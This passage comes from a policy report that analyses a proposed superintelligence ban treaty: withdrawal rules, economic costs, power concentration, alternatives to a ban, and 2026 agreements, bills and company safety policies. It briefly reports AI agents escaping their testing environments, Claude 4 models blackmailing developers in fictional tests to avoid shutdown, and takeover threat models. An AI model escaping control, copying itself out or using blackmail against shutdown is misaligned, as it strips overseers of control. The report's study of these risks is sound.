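This reasoning applies to a treaty with a high limit, under which an outsider would need a giant new building, but not to MIRI's much lower limit, which a few hundred chips in an existing office could exceed. It also focuses on outsiders, though a member that leaves may be more dangerous. The United States, for example, already has the data centres, and the largest could exceed the limit within hours of the withdrawal notice period ending.

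For this reason, Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice. They also require a departing state to first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, a condition they could not find in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would strongly deter a small country, but the United States would have to give up an industry worth trillions of dollars to exercise a legal right, and no president would do that. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice.

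A strict exit rule might lead a powerful state to break the treaty without formally leaving. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and accused the United States of breaking it. Russia did not formally withdraw, although doing so required only three months' notice.

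## What would a ban cost, and could it make the world less safe?

A treaty would have serious drawbacks even if every state complied. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead in technology, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Critics think these drawbacks are larger than supporters admit. They add that a ban could make a catastrophe more likely, and even PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, warns that a badly implemented pause can backfire.

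### What would people give up?

The largest benefit at stake is longer life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would cut their risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises average life expectancy when

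(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

If it gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas the Statement would allow it eventually. Bostrom also models waiting while safety improves. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%. He leaves out future generations here, and his earlier work found that counting them can justify very long delays. He also assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing, which is a guess. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

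AI's record so far is a firmer basis for estimating the loss. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 445* that AI systems were solving frontier proofs in mathematics by February. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug for lung scarring and has tested it in patients. Max Tegmark gives two more examples in his debate with the former White House adviser Dean Ball, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. One is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers look for drugs. The other is self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save over a million lives a year.

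A ban on superintelligence alone would have stopped none of this, because none of these systems outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who sees "simply no need" for superintelligence to get the most from AI. The losses would come later, as permitted systems approached the legal limit. Ball said in the debate that by about 2030 a system could have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and surpassed people at law and coding without being dangerous. He fears that any legal definition of superintelligence would ban that system too.

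A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would sacrifice much more. If it had taken effect when MIRI published its draft in November 2025, nobody could legally have trained the frontier models that followed, which almost certainly exceeded that limit. If it took effect today, researchers could keep using those models but would lose any discoveries that later models might make possible. Medicine would lose the least, since trials of drugs already found with AI could continue and the draft allows exceptions for medical AI.

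In medicine, more intelligence may also save less time than Bostrom hopes. Ball argues in his 2026 essay *2023* that no amount of intelligence can replace slow experiments. He expects AI to produce more good predictions but thinks they are of little use until somebody tests them, so he favours automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. He uses this point to cast doubt on a sudden AI takeover, but it also implies that a ban would forgo less medical progress, because a superintelligence that had to wait for experiments would cure diseases more slowly.

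### The economic exposure

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce of capital spending at nine large American and Chinese cloud companies. TrendForce expects the total to reach $957 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, and to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. That would be more than the previous two years combined, so a halt becomes more expensive the longer governments wait.

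Not all of that money would be lost. Some of it pays for ordinary cloud services, and data centres could keep running existing models. But investors are paying for growth, and a cap on training would remove a major reason to expect it. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, AI supports the American economy through companies' investment and through rising share prices, which encourage people to spend.

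Bivens roughly estimates the second effect in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*. If share prices fell from 40 times company earnings to 30, American households would lose about $10 trillion. They typically cut spending by about 2% of such a loss, which is $200 billion here, or roughly 0.65% of GDP. Lost investment would come on top of that. Bivens was writing about a possible bubble, and the same fall could happen without a ban if AI disappointed investors. A treaty would make the fall more certain but let governments choose its timing, which might help them prepare.

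### Could a ban concentrate power?

Ball argues in the debate that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do so, which would give it a monopoly. OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* said that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Under MIRI's draft, officials would know who owned large clusters of chips and where AI researchers worked. A government could abuse this information to deny computing power to a hostile newspaper or harass a scientist who criticised it.

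Governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and these powers have not led to a world dictatorship. But far more people depend on computing than on uranium, so controls on chips offer more opportunities for abuse.

Scher and colleagues answer that unrestricted development would concentrate power more than a ban would. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with minimal public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to agree early on how to share power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no incentive to share.

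MIRI's answer depends on the superintelligence obeying its owners. Scher and colleagues doubt that current methods can make it do so, and if they are right, the danger is extinction or permanent loss of control rather than a human dictatorship. The answer also depends on one developer getting too far ahead for rivals or governments to restrain it, although the leading companies are now close together. Finally, it depends on the treaty's own powers staying limited. Scher and colleagues propose shared control, narrow authority and transparency, but these safeguards would have to last for decades in countries with very different courts and police.

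MIRI has the better argument about the worst case, because people have overthrown many oppressive governments but might never overthrow one with an obedient superintelligence. Ball also worries about this kind of power, and in the Wiblin interview he warns of dangerous imbalances if AI companies become worth $50 trillion. But the treaty's powers would exist from its first day, while a dictatorship run by an AI company might never happen.

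### Could it push the work into secret state projects?

A ban might move research from companies that publish some of their failures to laboratories that publish nothing. Bostrom thinks an exemption for national security would be especially harmful, because it would shift work towards weapons and reduce democratic oversight, and might make safety research less competent. A state can also sign a ban and secretly break it on a large scale, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

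MIRI's draft has no general exemption for armed forces, which removes one of these routes. Even without a ban, governments have reasons to hide such projects, as the Manhattan Project showed. Scher and colleagues think large secret AI facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear as governments recognise what superintelligence could do for them. A treaty could at least limit the chips available to such projects.

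Suspicion between governments is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders who suspect another country of running a secret project might have to weigh the risk that the project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A false suspicion could therefore lead a government to restart the race to superintelligence.

### Could progress leap when the ban ends?

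If a treaty limits training but not research or chip production, unused capability builds up. Suppose a ban lasts five years, better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold each year, and the world's stock of chips doubles each year (the second rate is invented). The capacity for effective training would then have grown by

3⁵ × 2⁵ = 243 × 32 ≈ 7,800 times.

A developer could use much of this at once, and society would have no experience with the intermediate systems. In Bostrom's extreme case, a ban lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could govern it.

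No one has tested this in AI, because no one has paused development. The research restrictions and possible caps on chip production that MIRI proposes would address the mechanism directly. If they held the stock of chips constant and slowed algorithmic gains to 30% a year, the total gain over the same five years would be only a factor of about 3.7 (1.3⁵). Governments could also raise the training limit in steps. The danger therefore comes mainly from a partial ban, or from a full one that collapses.

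The draft is still vulnerable to a collapse because it lets owners keep their chips. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose this because it would also take away today's useful AI.

### Could it hold back only the law-abiding?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, since rivals could probably catch up within months. It is much weaker against a treaty that binds both the United States and China, unless one of them cheats or an outsider overtakes them.

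*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a shared moratorium can be rational if fear of disaster is great enough, but concedes that the room for one "currently appears limited". Tegmark is more optimistic and thinks the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence includes a story from Elon Musk, who said that Chinese officials looked alarmed when he raised the possibility in 2023. The story is second-hand, and the officials' alarm doesn't show that China would stop if it thought it could control what it built.

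A ban could also weaken defences in countries that obeyed it. Criminals would keep the open models they had already downloaded, while companies could not train stronger ones to find security flaws or design vaccines. Bostrom lists this longer exposure to existing dangers among the drawbacks of a pause. A ban would also stop attackers from getting much stronger models, so the overall effect depends on whether new models help defenders more than attackers.

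### What critics would do instead

**Licensing** is the alternative closest to a ban. In a 2023 post, OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit the most capable projects. Tegmark also defends licensing, even though he supports the Statement. In the debate, he compares it to the rule that before building a reactor, a company must show it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Ball replies that aviation regulators check specific parts and procedures and never ask a company to prove that a plane won't crash. He also expects industries threatened by AI to use a licensing agency to block harmless competitors.

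A licensing agency could stop an uncontrollable system only if companies needed its approval before training. Licensing would work as a ban if the agency demanded proof of control and nobody could supply it, but if the agency accepted weaker evidence, it might approve the system by mistake. The main difference from the Statement is that one agency would decide each case, without waiting for scientific consensus or public support.

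**Liability** is Ball's starting point for most harms. Companies could release new technology but would pay damages if they acted recklessly, and legislators would write standards as experience accumulated. Ball admits that this fails for the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Courts could punish a company whose agents broke into another firm, but they could not compensate anyone after extinction, so liability would protect against an uncontrollable system only by deterring its developer beforehand.

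Others would rely on **defensive technology** to strengthen defenders early. Scher and colleagues cite Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* as an example of this approach. Better computer security and vaccines would make it harder for a rogue system to seize power, but would not prevent anyone from building one. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders could keep up, because attack may take far fewer resources than defence in some fields, such as biological weapons, and a superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody had prepared for.

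Ball is more confident in his essay because he thinks taking over the world requires money, hidden knowledge and the cooperation of many people, which intelligence alone can't supply. He would support a ban if he believed an AI could master molecular engineering almost overnight. One reader objected that an AI wouldn't need such sudden mastery to take over, since one that could do every economically relevant task might succeed through ordinary politics, industry and bioweapons. The reader is right that Ball's main example, predicting exactly where rivers will form on a dry planet, is far harder than seizing power.

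**Limits on specific uses** control what people do with a model without restricting the model itself. Ball prefers controls at physical choke points, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. That would obstruct a terrorist and perhaps a rogue AI that needed a laboratory. Laws could also keep AI out of nuclear command. But a rule on use constrains only the people using a system, and an uncontrollable system might act without a user.

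Some proposals would slow development at a chosen stage instead. Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could test the actual system and use it to help with safety. The United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. A pause would come too late if the system was already uncontrollable. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

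In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He thinks GDP could still double every year during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is even partly right, most of the economic benefit could come before superintelligence. But existing AI would be transforming the economy very fast, and governments would have only until 2040 to learn how to control superintelligence.

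## How much have governments and companies agreed to so far?

By early December 2026, no government had agreed to delay superintelligence by even one year, while *AI 2040* imagines a ten-year delay. Binding laws, mainly in the European Union, already forbid some uses of AI. The international texts on frontier models that governments and companies signed in 2026 are all voluntary, and none rules out building any kind of system.

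| Instrument | Date | Parties | Binding? | Is anything forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 20 technology organisations | No | Only what each company decides |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | States that ratify it | Yes | No specific practice |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | United States, China | No | AI control of the decision to use them |
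| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | In effect since February 2025 | EU members | Yes | Yes, a list of uses |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries, European Commission | No | No |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | September 2026 | United States, China | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced 23 September 2026 | United States | Only if Congress passes it | Superintelligence |
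| Paris declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine countries, nine companies | No | No |
| US–China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | United States, China | No | Military decisions without human involvement |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2026 | 128 states | Not yet decided | Not yet |

### Banned uses in Europe

The EU AI Act contains the clearest red lines with legal force. When its bans took effect on 2 February 2025, there were eight. Companies and public bodies may not use AI to:

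- manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty with similar results;
- score people on their behaviour and then treat them unfairly because of the score;
- predict that somebody will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone;
- collect faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
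- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sort people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- identify people remotely and in real time in public places for policing, apart from listed exceptions such as finding a missing person.

Regulators can fine a company that crosses these red lines up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the red lines only restrict how AI is used, so a system that copied itself onto a stranger's server would not violate any of them.

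The EU's AI Act regulates the largest models rather than banning them. Developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. That might keep a superintelligence from being sold in Europe, but it would do less to stop anyone from building one, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, as well as military and national-security work.

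States that ratify the Council of Europe's convention must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each state decides this for itself, so a government could ratify the convention without banning anything.

### The UN in September

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He wanted countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI must never be allowed to do. According to Stanciuc, he also described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off.

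Türk named no system, but OpenAI's agents had escaped in this way that summer, and Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. Taken literally, his test would already have ruled out some leading models. The test has no legal force because his office cannot bind states. He also plans to raise the matter directly with the companies, which fits his complaint that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI.

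Two weeks later, Finland and Norway led a group of governments in issuing a joint statement. Reports differ on how many countries joined. Aguirre, in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, counted 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 and the European Commission. The official list, on the President of Finland's page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 names on 21 September. Two of them are Finnish and one is the president of the Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The list remains open to new names.

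The leaders agreed that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request was that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

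A treaty on superintelligence would need those pieces. But the Call doesn't set a threshold or name anyone to set one, and crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. Suppose the institution set one at AI that can do most AI research alone. A company could cross it and use the system to train a successor before ministers met. The Call would not require the company to stop before or after the meeting. The leaders did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, though one would be compatible with what they said about human control.

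Aguirre welcomed the calls for action but wanted "practical solutions", including criminal liability for executives and barring companies from national markets if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Market exclusion is a useful idea for this group because its members could impose it without American or Chinese consent. The EU countries, Canada and Australia together are a large market for AI services.

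On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The council can impose duties on every UN member, which makes it the quickest legal route to a worldwide red line. But the United States could veto a resolution imposing one, and the day before the briefing President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

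### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, President Macron hosted around 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting text is called both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on the list.

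The wording also changed. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", which matters a good deal for a treaty, but neither explains who would verify what.

The most specific promise comes from the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, who commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model within their control, even one still in training or used only by their own staff. Covering internal use is an improvement, since the escapes of 2026 happened inside companies. But a copy that escapes to somebody else's computer is no longer within the developer's control, so the promise doesn't cover the case that worries people most. The developers also didn't agree on when they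 would have to use these mechanisms.

The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. How much a developer has promised therefore depends on its country's standards, and is very little if the country has none. On institutions, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", which is more tentative than the Call's proposal. The declaration sets no capability or compute thresholds and, like the Call, contains no ban on superintelligence.

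*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. That is right if the declaration was meant to restrict anybody. It could still help make test results comparable and get companies and governments to share incident reports, and inspectors under a later treaty would want both.

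By the dates of these lists, 24 countries had signed the Call or the Paris declaration. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had signed both. The United States and China had signed neither, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration either.

### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners had a better chance with a narrower red line on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ministers and UN officials hoped that the convention's review conference in November would open negotiations on a treaty.

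Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November a UN arms conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a stronger mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate.

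The 98 states could leave the consensus forum and write their own treaty, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, but the treaties still changed the way many armies fight. This route looks much less promising for superintelligence, because a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that might build it.

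### Washington and Beijing

A year before Trump's speech in September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Trump also resists regulation at home, and at the Shenzhen summit in November he warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

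China's stated position is nearly the reverse. Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At both of the autumn's summits, Xi said that AI should stay under human control. He did not sign the Call, though the leaders who did used almost the same words. China has not offered to stop developing any kind of AI system. A government can support human control without giving anything up until someone has to decide whether a particular model is controllable.

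When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced two agreements on AI. One was to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The other was to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment. A channel could keep either country from mistaking a runaway agent's cyberattack for an act of war. It would also put part of the second stage of MIRI's plan in place well before any limit on training.

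The dialogue's name is misleading. The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue therefore covers AI in general, including chatbots and drones. If the new usage spreads, negotiators who want to ban superintelligence will have to explain that they don't mean all AI, and an imprecise text could be read as referring to either.

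The Shenzhen meeting in November seemed to produce a red line on the use of AI. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). However, Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves 200 targets in a morning.

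In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrower but firmer, because the White House published it at the time. In Shenzhen, Trump said the two sides agreed they needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China repeated in its account that AI should be "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

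Trump seems to object mainly to international bodies and to regulation, and he has been willing to make deals directly with Xi. The MIRI draft starts as a deal between the United States and China, so its prospects are slightly better than Trump's UN speech suggests. But MIRI wants both countries to stop training frontier models, and neither leader has suggested anything like that.

### A bill in Congress, and campaigns elsewhere

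The strongest official text on superintelligence is a bill to ban it. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, and introduced it with Greg Casar on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill has no provision for lifting the ban.

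The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). About 2,300 H100s could do that much computing in 100 days at half their peak speed, so the pause would affect many companies besides the largest. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

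This condition for relaxing the pause is easy to check, but it has little to do with whether anyone has learned to control AI. A president could relax the pause by quickly filling the department with people who would write lenient rules, or keep it in place by leaving a few posts empty.

People who tried to evade the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the business. The department would remove dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, from frontier systems. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though this might not be possible if the system had already escaped.

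Another clause in the bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls. This partly answers the objection that the bill would hold back only the United States. But the domestic ban would take effect whether or not China agreed, and Congress cannot make an unwilling president negotiate well. Aguirre's proposal for a conditional American pause would give China a clearer incentive to agree.

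The bill has almost no chance in its present form. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump could veto it.

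The bill may matter more as an early position in the 2028 presidential campaign. In September, several possible candidates published plans for regulating AI. A few employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself. They are a tiny part of the industry's workforce, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

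The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 UK parliamentarians from both houses had joined a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. One of them, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, wanted Britain to champion an international agreement against developing superintelligence until people know how to contain it. Legislators in Canada are campaigning too. Neither country has banned superintelligence, but both governments have signed the Paris declaration, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

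### What companies have promised

Most leading developers have published thresholds of their own. A typical policy lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches each one. These policies work differently from red lines, though they can look similar.

| Question | Company threshold | Red line in a binding treaty |
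|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The company | States, by agreement |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed it? | The company's staff, sometimes with outside testers | Inspectors or a body that the states appoint |
| Who can change it? | The company | The states, under the treaty's rules |
| What happens after a crossing? | Usually stronger safeguards | The developer must stop, and others can penalise it |

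At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic went further by promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. A company can raise its threshold and continue without breaking this promise. Similarly, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

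Anthropic once had the nearest thing to a company red line. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the commitment. If it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, they would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. Tests were less decisive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a determined state, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. And governments had not followed with rules that would bind everyone. Anthropic instead promised regular public reports on risk and a published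 plan for improving safety. It might still delay development, but only under narrower conditions, for instance if it led the field and saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

The first reason is the prisoner's dilemma from RAND's model, with companies in place of countries. It is a reasonable argument, but it also supports an agreement that binds competitors too. Critics can fairly answer that Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made its promise in 2023, and that a commitment that lapses when rivals race was never much of a constraint. Both arguments suggest that nobody should rely on a single company to hold back when doing so would hurt its business.

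American state law has made company policies slightly firmer. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. OpenAI has proposed common limits based on perplexity, which would hold several companies to the same measure if they agreed on a number.

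### Will the Global Call's deadline be met?

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments will almost certainly not have an agreement on red lines in force by the Global Call's deadline. They are not negotiating one, and states have never written, ratified and begun to enforce a major arms treaty that quickly.

The organisers' timetable required only a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement to start negotiations. The Call from Finland and Norway comes closest, but its signers only want states to explore an institution, and they list no red lines to negotiate. The assembly could in principle still adopt a resolution before the new year, and American opposition would not prevent that because no country has a veto there. But governments would have to move much faster than they have all autumn.

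The next realistic chances for agreement are in 2027. *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Britain wants to take international norms on AI to the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Guterres's deadline for a UN framework is also in 2027, but his term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, the same day as the Global Call's deadline. It will therefore be up to his successor to press governments for the framework.
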